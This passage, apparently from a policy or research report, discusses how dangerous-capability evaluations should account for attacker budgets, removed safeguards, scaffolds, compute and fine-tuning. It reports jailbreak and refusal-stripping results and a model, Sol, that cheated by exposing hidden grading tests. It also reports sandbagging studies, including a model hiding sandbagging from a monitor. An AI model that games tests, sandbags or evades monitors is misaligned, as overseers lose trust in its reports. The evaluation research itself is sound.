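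The objection therefore holds against the second step as companies now write it, but leaves the first mostly intact. Without the test of ability, OpenAI would have had less reason to encrypt Astra's weights or restrict staff use of the model, since neither precaution depends on how the public product behaves. The rule lacks a definite limit on residual risk and someone other than the developer to apply it. Bowen and colleagues would give government bodies the detailed results and access to the model without mitigations, which would help an outside body apply a limit but would not define one.

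Even a law that holds companies to their own frameworks depends on those frameworks being clearly worded. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and possibly California's new law, by releasing its latest coding model. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A promise to minimise a risk "sufficiently" would be hard to enforce under such a law.

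## The case for matching the test to what attackers could do

After removing a model's safeguards, testers still have to decide how much effort to put into raising its score. They could stop at a basic scaffold, build a better one, or spend months fine-tuning the model for the task. The invented hacking model scored 44%, 53% or 61% depending on which they chose. People who take the third position would give testers the access, money, skill and time that a realistic attacker would have, and count the best score they can reach with those resources.

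The Frontier Model Forum says testers should consider how much the relevant attackers would invest, which techniques they could use, and what alternatives they have. The alternatives matter because someone who can download an equally capable model has little reason to spend weeks jailbreaking a closed one. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all mention attackers' resources in their instructions to testers.

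### The attacker's budget

The position can be written as a formula:

ability(*a*, *b*) = the highest score(*m*) of any method *m* that is available with access *a* and has cost(*m*) ≤ *b*

A method *m* is everything the attacker does to get results from the model, including prompts, jailbreaks, scaffolds, extra training and repeated attempts. Access *a* is what the attacker can reach, such as the public product or the weights, and it determines which methods are possible. The budget *b* sets separate limits on money, skill and time, and a method has to stay within each of them. A model reaches a threshold if its ability is high enough when used by at least one kind of attacker the threshold is meant to cover.

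Suppose there are two attackers. A lone novice has $1,000, two weeks, and enough skill to follow published instructions. A funded team has $2 million, six months, and specialists in hacking and machine learning. The threshold is 50%, as before.

| Method (all figures invented) | Access needed | Money | Time | Skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, basic scaffold | Public product | $50 | 1 day | Follows instructions | 4% |
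| Published jailbreak, basic scaffold | Public product | $300 | 1 week | Follows instructions | 31% |
| Published jailbreak, better scaffold | Public product | $40,000 | 2 months | Software engineers | 37% |
| Copy with refusals removed, basic scaffold | Open weights | $800 | 1 week | Follows instructions | 44% |
| Copy with refusals removed, better scaffold | Open weights | $40,000 | 2 months | Software engineers | 53% |
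| Fine-tuned for hacking, better scaffold | Open weights | $1.5 million | 5 months | Machine-learning specialists | 61% |

The 37% is the product of two earlier figures. The jailbreak gets the model to attempt about 70% of the tasks, and with the better scaffold the model solves 53% of those.

If the weights stay closed and secure, the novice can reach 31% and the team 37%, so the model is below the threshold. If the developer publishes the weights, the novice can reach 44% and the team 61%, and the model is above it. A rule that always tested without safeguards and with a good scaffold would use 53% in both cases.

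Neither result is very stable. A better jailbreak that got the closed model to attempt 95% of the tasks would raise the team's score to about 50%. If the threshold covered only novices, as many biology thresholds do, the open model would pass at 44% until someone published the better scaffold. Novices could then use it at almost no cost and reach 53%.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a more skilled group can remove them and publish the result. So testers can't safely assume that each attacker is limited to what their own budget allows.

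For closed models, this position also has a milder form of the circularity problem, because good safeguards keep attackers' scores low. Testers can avoid this by assuming that a determined attacker will eventually find a jailbreak that works, and using a version without refusals as a stand-in for the jailbroken model. They would then mostly agree with people who favour testing without safeguards, though the two groups could still disagree about how good a scaffold to build and whether to train the model further.

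### From a chat window to stolen weights

Someone with only a chat window can reword requests, try again, and use whatever tools the company has built in, so the relevant versions for this attacker are the as-deployed and jailbroken ones. The company can see the conversations and close the account, which limits how many attempts the attacker gets.

An attacker with access to a model's programming interface can send requests from their own software. They can then add a scaffold, automate many attempts, and split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. They can also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of one model can miss this, for example when one model is good at ideas and another at carrying them out. For this level of access, testers should use a jailbroken model with the best scaffold the attacker could build, or a version with its safeguards removed as an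 upper estimate.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both an open-weight model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper argues that restricting open weights does not fix the more fundamental weakness. This goes too far, because a company that hosts the model can inspect the training data, run classifiers on the result, and withdraw access. But no one yet knows how to reliably detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. The version that should count is therefore the model after any training that could get past the company's checks, whether that training removes refusals or adds skill.

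When a model's weights are open, every version an attacker could make is relevant, including one heavily fine-tuned for a dangerous task. Users can also edit the parameters directly or merge the model with another. No one monitors these attempts, so their number depends only on how much computing power the attacker can afford.

An attacker with stolen weights can use all the same methods, but must be able to steal them first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes five tiers of thief defined by RAND, a research organisation. The second tier includes a single person with good security skills who has a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth covers the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

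Google DeepMind uses these tiers to argue that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a serious theft risk at the third tier. By that reasoning, theft matters less for a threshold about novices than for one about well-funded experts. The argument assumes that thieves would keep the weights to themselves, since novices could get them too if the thieves published them.

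### Why the released version of an open-weight model means little

Most of the case for judging a model as deployed depends on the company controlling users' access to it. The company gives up that control when it releases the model's weights, and users can then remove both filters and refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

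Researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning by other researchers. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost tens of dollars. In the invented example, safeguards like these would add little to the $800 that a novice needs.

The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

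Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because users can't restore what the model never learned. But Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without material on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Filtering the data reduces the model's ability itself, so a developer that does it well gets credit in a worst-case test, while one that relies on refusals gets almost none.

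### What attackers can extract and what the model may do unprompted

Some thresholds cover harm that a model might cause without an attacker, such as inserting a flaw that nobody asked for when writing a company's code. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates this problem from misuse by attackers.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most a human attacker could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Testers take the attacker's place, and the estimate is sound if they are at least as capable as the attacker. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled.

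*Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model's own behaviour could become when real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. Evaluators need a stand-in for the model itself, a version that performs at least as dangerously as the real one might. They can get one by prompting a helpful-only version or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

Human-bounding elicitation fails if attackers are better than the testers, or become better later. A company that hosts a model can repeat the test as methods improve. Retesting is much less useful after an open release, because the company can no longer respond by restricting the model, and no red team can match the entire machine-learning research community.

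Generalization-bounding elicitation has different weaknesses. Helpful-only training will probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, but it could fail to stop a model from sandbagging on only a few strategically important ones. Fine-tuning can fail if there are too few training examples, if human graders can't distinguish a weak effort from a strong one, or if the model never tries the strategies the training would reward.

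Redwood Research did not think models at the time could do such targeted sandbagging. That assumption is harder to rely on now that Astra, when instructed to, has hidden most of its sandbagging from a monitor.

The budget formula covers only human attackers. When the concern is sabotage by the model itself, an attacker's money and skill are irrelevant, and testers need to know what the company lets the model access. A developer could run an excellent worst-case test that assumes a funded team of attackers and still learn little about the risk of sabotage.

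### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The clearest example of an attacker-based test is the one OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The company's researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure, specialised data, and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

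The researchers made one version that almost never refused, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They compared these with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they also had scores from human experts.

On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the experts, who scored about 20%, but it did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

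Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking. The released model hadn't refused any of the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't uncover any hidden ability. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach too soon. No model, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably couldn't, so the same test result implies different abilities for the two attackers.

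According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already openly available.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did.

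Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of comparing a model with existing ones. Each release in a series could add very little, and later releases could still end up above a dangerous level. That is a good reason to keep an absolute threshold alongside the comparison.

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days. OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. It considered the sixth, which called for clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

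This matters because o3 was an important reference point. It had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on laboratory protocols. Outsiders could see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold.

METR also notes that the assumptions about the attacker excluded anyone with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

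### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not said which attackers they were worried about.

The release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.ai shows how much this now matters. Z.ai introduced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It released the weights on August 28, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*. By Z.ai's figures, the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws, but was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks.

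Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged release. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders some time and lets the company change its mind before it releases the weights. It doesn't reduce what a funded team can do once the weights are out, and the account of GLM-5.3 gives no scores for a maliciously fine-tuned version.

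Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, was much more critical. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders can benefit from the model too.

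That finding matters more for the novice than for the funded team. If simple techniques work, a novice doesn't need to find or make a modified copy. A capable team could have trained the refusals away anyway, so better refusals would have made little difference to it. Hardware is another obstacle for a novice who wants to run the model privately, since even the smallest workable setup needs 217 GB of memory.

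In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published an explicitly attacker-based framework by Tse and colleagues. It divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer itself. Under the framework, developers should judge an open-weight model by what the last group could extract through fine-tuning, and should treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before release. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and any versions others might make by modifying it. Z.ai's next major release will be the first chance to see whether it follows the framework.

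The framework also recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. If developers compare the released model with a threshold, lowering the threshold is a rough way to allow for later fine-tuning. But if they have already fine-tuned the model as hard as a well-resourced attacker could, lowering the threshold for the same reason counts the fine-tuning twice. The lack of monitoring, or methods that nobody has invented yet, could still justify some reduction.

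### Guessed budgets, later methods and the stopping point

Critics can object that attackers' budgets are guesses. Nobody has a reliable list of the people who want to misuse AI or of how much money they have. A developer that wants a low score can therefore assume an attacker with little money and little patience. Zhang shows that developers have plenty of room to do this, because the policies of twelve of them contain labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", often with no further explanation. Magic, a small AI company, was unusually specific. One of its cyber thresholds assumes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing power.

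Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money, and time. Each attribute has tiers, which run from under $1,000 to more than $10 million for money, and from under a day to more than six months for time. Rating the attributes separately helps with unusual cases, such as a small extremist cell with little money but a lot of knowledge and patience. It also helps testers choose between, say, five attempts at each task and 100.

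Writing the guess down lets others challenge it, though it doesn't make the guess accurate. Developers could also report the cheapest method they found that reaches the threshold. In the invented example, that method would take $40,000 and two months with open weights. A regulator could then consider whether anyone dangerous has $40,000, which is easier to judge than whether a model is safe against "well-resourced" actors.

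A harder objection is that methods improve after release. The formula gives an answer for one date, but a given method usually becomes cheaper as people publish tools and the price of computing falls. Frontier Model Forum's suggestions of a margin or an expiry date work reasonably well for a hosted model, which the company can retest and restrict. An expiry date achieves little for open weights. If a later test puts a released model in the most dangerous category, Tse and colleagues can offer only measures outside the model, such as stronger defences in the rest of society. The test before release therefore has to include a forecast of what attackers will be able to do for as long as people use the model, and no one knows how to do that well.

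Finally, a worst-case test has no natural stopping point, because testers can always try another training set, another scaffold or another thousand attempts. Casper and colleagues say exhaustive testing would take too much compute, since even one standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many ways and researchers don't yet know which variations are redundant.

The attacker's budget helps testers decide when to stop, because they can do so once they have clearly put in more money, skill and time than the attacker could. But testers who spend $2 million may still miss a better method that another team could find with the same budget. A high score therefore shows that the attacker could reach the threshold, while a low score shows only that these testers did not. How much weight a low score deserves depends on how much better the testers were than the attacker.

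## How far results move with scaffolding, fine-tuning and computing power

The choice of version matters more when extra work by testers changes a model's score by a larger amount. METR tried to measure this effect in 2024 by running a series of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, mostly question answering and coding. The raw pretrained model solved about 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold that let it run commands. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, solved about 30% with the same scaffold, a gain METR reports as 26 percentage points.

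METR then changed the agent's prompts, gave it tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose another 8 points, to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's extra training improved METR's best agent about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did, so testing only the raw model would have missed roughly a generation of progress. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently. The 26-point figure may overstate the gain from OpenAI's training, because METR worked for only a day or two on getting the raw model to work. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's customer interface, so the 8-point gain from its own improvements may be too low.

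Later measurements partly support METR's conclusion for scaffolds. For computing power, they mostly don't.

### Good and bad scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model was run with three scaffolds. One was a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Another made the model write a full plan before acting. The most elaborate divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress.

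On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus had the largest gap of the three Anthropic models on the harder questions, although it was the strongest of them and Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models.

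METR (2026) found a much smaller effect. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. One possible reason is that people usually check in on these products as they work, whereas METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

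The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Starace's figure is the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, while METR compared two competent ones. Switching to a famous scaffold may add little if the tester already has a good one, but using a poor scaffold can lower the model's score a lot. In 2024, METR also found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent on the same model.

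Different scaffolds can also solve different tasks, which an average score doesn't show. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading scaffolds on 300 software problems, all using OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Some of the extra 37 probably came from luck, since using five scaffolds gives the model five attempts at each problem. But an attacker trying to get into a particular system can also try all five, so for that attacker the combined score is closer to the model's real ability than the best single score.

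### More computing power during the test

The largest recent gains come from letting models work for longer. Researchers often express the result as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. They measure length by the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' horizons, defined there as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' horizon on narrow hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

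The extra computing isn't expensive. In AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

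AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the average gain is 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If a framework set its threshold at 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens at that rate. Two honest testers, one using 10 million tokens and the other 20 million, would reach opposite conclusions about the same version of the model with the same safeguards and scaffold.

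Hacking results may be unusually sensitive to computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, including AISI's hacking tests. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, it compared the compute limits that testers usually set with much higher ones.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
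|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. HealthBench's limit was very low, but raising it about 600-fold still added almost nothing. The mathematics figure is shaky because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

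AISI suspects that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, who let models resubmit an answer many times, give this some support. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Someone breaking into a server gets that feedback immediately, while someone growing a virus may wait days for it. A written biology test with a modest token limit is therefore probably less misleading than a hacking test with the same limit. This is an inference from benchmarks on other subjects, and none of these studies tested it on weapons-related biology.

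Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in hacking ability that AISI measured was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that estimates this gain from last year's model will therefore tend to guess too low.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the gains from extra computing power at test time shrink and eventually level off for models of every period. A model trained with a tenth of another's computing power needs roughly 25 times as much at test time to match it. An attacker therefore can't turn a weak model into a strong one just by leaving it running. But the gains can keep growing well beyond the limit a tester has chosen, and a threshold decision depends on whether they levelled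 off before or after that limit.

Some low limits exist for good reasons. The AI Security Institute kept its 2.5-million-token cap because success rates without it were so high that it could no longer calculate a horizon. The cap also lets it compare models over time. But a capped figure can't support a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold. For some tests, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaces the single score with a curve of performance against the amount of reasoning, so readers can at least see whether performance is still rising where the curve ends.

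### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

Results can vary greatly even when the setup stays fixed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at 50% reliability. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

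METR could score those runs in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

All three estimates use the same runs of the same model. The middle one is so uncertain because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of its longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

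METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI progress, neither of which suggested a sudden leap. That judgment seems reasonable, but it is more about the trend than about Sol. OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" version as well as the final one, but removing a model's refusals doesn't resolve how to score its cheating.

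The best way to score a run in which the model cheats probably depends on the threshold. A model that breaks into the program grading it has shown some hacking skill, which a cyber threshold should count. The break-in is much weaker evidence about whether the model could do the weeks of honest research that the task represents. For a threshold about automated research, marking the run as a failure is sensible, but it gives a cautious minimum, since the model might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the estimate considerably by rewriting the instructions.

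### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

There are fewer clean measurements of fine-tuning than of scaffolds or computing power. Fine-tuning made a large difference to raw GPT-4 but little difference to the hacking ability of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained well. Its effect also depends on the scaffold. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned coding model did worse on at least one scaffold that it had not trained with. A tester who fine-tunes a model with one scaffold and tests it with another may therefore lose part of the gain.

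Much of the best evidence on fine-tuning comes from research on sandbagging, where a model hides an ability. To test whether a hidden ability can be recovered, researchers need a model that they know has one. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

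Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of a model's hidden performance on tasks that called for long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had only poor examples but could tell good answers from bad, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided that the examples weren't too poor. They warned that fine-tuning might become unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. This is a problem for the highest cyber thresholds, because few people could demonstrate a new attack on a hardened system.

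Hofstätter and colleagues tried a wider range of techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including prompts with worked examples and training against refusals. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to the summary of that work in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Identifying sandbagging models is harder than making them stop. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to work out which ones. After 160 hours of work, without being allowed to train the models, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and missed a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and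 permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a capability threshold, because the regulator needs to know what the model can do, not whether its earlier low score came from concealment or a poor test.

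In the same contest, however, neither training the models not to refuse nor fine-tuning them on tasks where they weren't holding back removed the sandbagging. A model with its safeguards removed can therefore still hide an ability. This gives testers a reason to fine-tune even a closed model with secure weights, to check that its score reflects its full ability, whether or not an attacker could do the same.

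Reinforcement learning may also be a weaker check than Greenblatt and colleagues found. It reinforces the better of a model's many attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt is equally bad. Jang and colleagues trained models to deliberately avoid good answers on biosecurity or AI research tasks, in a setup partly modelled on OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. These models resisted reinforcement learning while performing normally on related tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability, and monitors that read the models' reasoning could detect that they were avoiding good answers.

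Researchers are developing both models that hide their abilities and methods for recovering those abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes sandbagging models trained with the testers' methods in mind. One of those methods is a short course of fine-tuning on answers written in pirate English, which earlier work had found surprisingly effective at stopping sandbagging. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues gave four models instructions and incentives to answer wrongly, then switched off a small share of the components, those whose connections to one another had weakened most. This recovered part of the suppressed ability and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

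All these models hid their abilities because researchers told or trained them to. Taylor and colleagues caution that it could be harder to elicit the full abilities of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model could also be easier to detect if it has to reason openly about sandbagging.

Evidence about ordinary models is more limited. To sandbag without instructions, a model would have to notice that it was being tested. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back during training if they had enough information about it. The models did so more often when they came across the information themselves than when the prompt supplied it. They could work out such a strategy but showed little inclination to carry it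 out. If a model did sandbag, a monitor might miss it, as happened with Astra.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch more serious misbehavior. By the same reasoning, a much better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might only have learned to avoid detection.

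### Calculating a safety margin

METR (2024) proposed an example protocol in which developers build in a safety margin by adjusting the measured score for later improvements before they compare it with the threshold. In its simplest form, the developer has to act if

measured score + expected later gain ≥ threshold

The invented model scored 44% on hacking tasks with its refusals removed and a basic scaffold, below the 50% threshold. If the developer expects later work to add 8 points, as METR's agent improvements did in 2024, the adjusted score is 52% and the duty applies. That estimate would have been about right, since the better scaffold in the example brought the model to 53%. If the developer instead added 28 points, Starace's largest gap, the adjusted score would be 72%, and the developer would have to act on any model that scored 22% or more.

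The hard part of the calculation is choosing which gain to use. If a developer uses the average of past gains, its margin will be too small about half the time. A cautious developer would use a gain near the largest seen on similar tasks and accept that it will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily. Gains in question answering or mathematics may be poor predictors of gains in hacking.

Time horizons tend to grow by multiplication, so the adjustment for them looks different:

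adjusted horizon = measured horizon × gain from better elicitation × 2^(months until the next test ÷ doubling time)

The last term covers the new models that a developer will train before its next full assessment. AISI's hacking figures supply plausible values. The measured horizon is 2 hours with the small token limit, and the larger limit multiplies it by 7. AISI had estimated, using the small limit, that the horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose that the threshold is 40 hours, which is an invented figure, and that the next test is six months away:

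2 × 7 × 2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 34 hours

The developer is below the threshold, but not by much. If it waits nine months instead of six, the estimate rises to about 53 hours and it has to act now. It also has to act now if growth is 60% faster, as AISI found for the larger limit, because the doubling time falls to about 2.9 months and the six-month estimate rises to about 58 hours.

The longer a developer wants to go between tests, the larger its margin below the threshold therefore has to be. Anthropic's old rule accounted for this by calling for a new assessment once six months of better techniques had built up, which didn't require anyone to estimate the gain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests scheduling the next test according to how fast techniques are improving in each field. By that standard, six months is rather long for hacking, since even at AISI's slower rate the horizon would grow by a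 factor of about 2.4 between tests.

METR has used the same approach. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Starting from the top of that range instead of the central estimate more than doubles the figure before any growth is added. METR then projected the trend aggressively six months ahead and judged that further development in that time would pose low risk if the trend held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new training method, and no margin based on past gains can rule that out either.

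The growth term overstates how quickly a finished model already on sale will improve, because the doubling time comes from comparing one model with its successors. For a finished model, the developer has to allow only for better scaffolds, further fine-tuning and cheaper computing. Estimates of how quickly these improve the same model are much less certain, because most studies compare different models.

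### When one test is enough

One test can be enough if the model is far from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even a large measurement error wouldn't matter then, so a quick comparison with an older model may do. METR's 2024 protocol used a very cautious version of this rule. It considered a substantial risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI unlikely if a model's horizon was under one hour on the protocol's own scale, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. Small models can still fall below a limit like that, but the leading models exceeded it some time ago.

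Closer to the threshold, a low score is convincing only if further work had stopped raising it. AISI is trying to define the smallest informative budget by checking whether a model still completes new tasks as the budget rises. If the score stops rising, that is good evidence about the scaffold tested, and stronger evidence if a different scaffold gives a similar result.

Testers also have to check why a model failed. METR distinguishes real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult concept, from spurious ones that a little work would fix. Spurious failures include refusals, software bugs and giving up with most of the budget unused. Under METR's guidelines, testers should fix these failures or count those runs as successes, and should use whichever version of the model performs best. Only real failures count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

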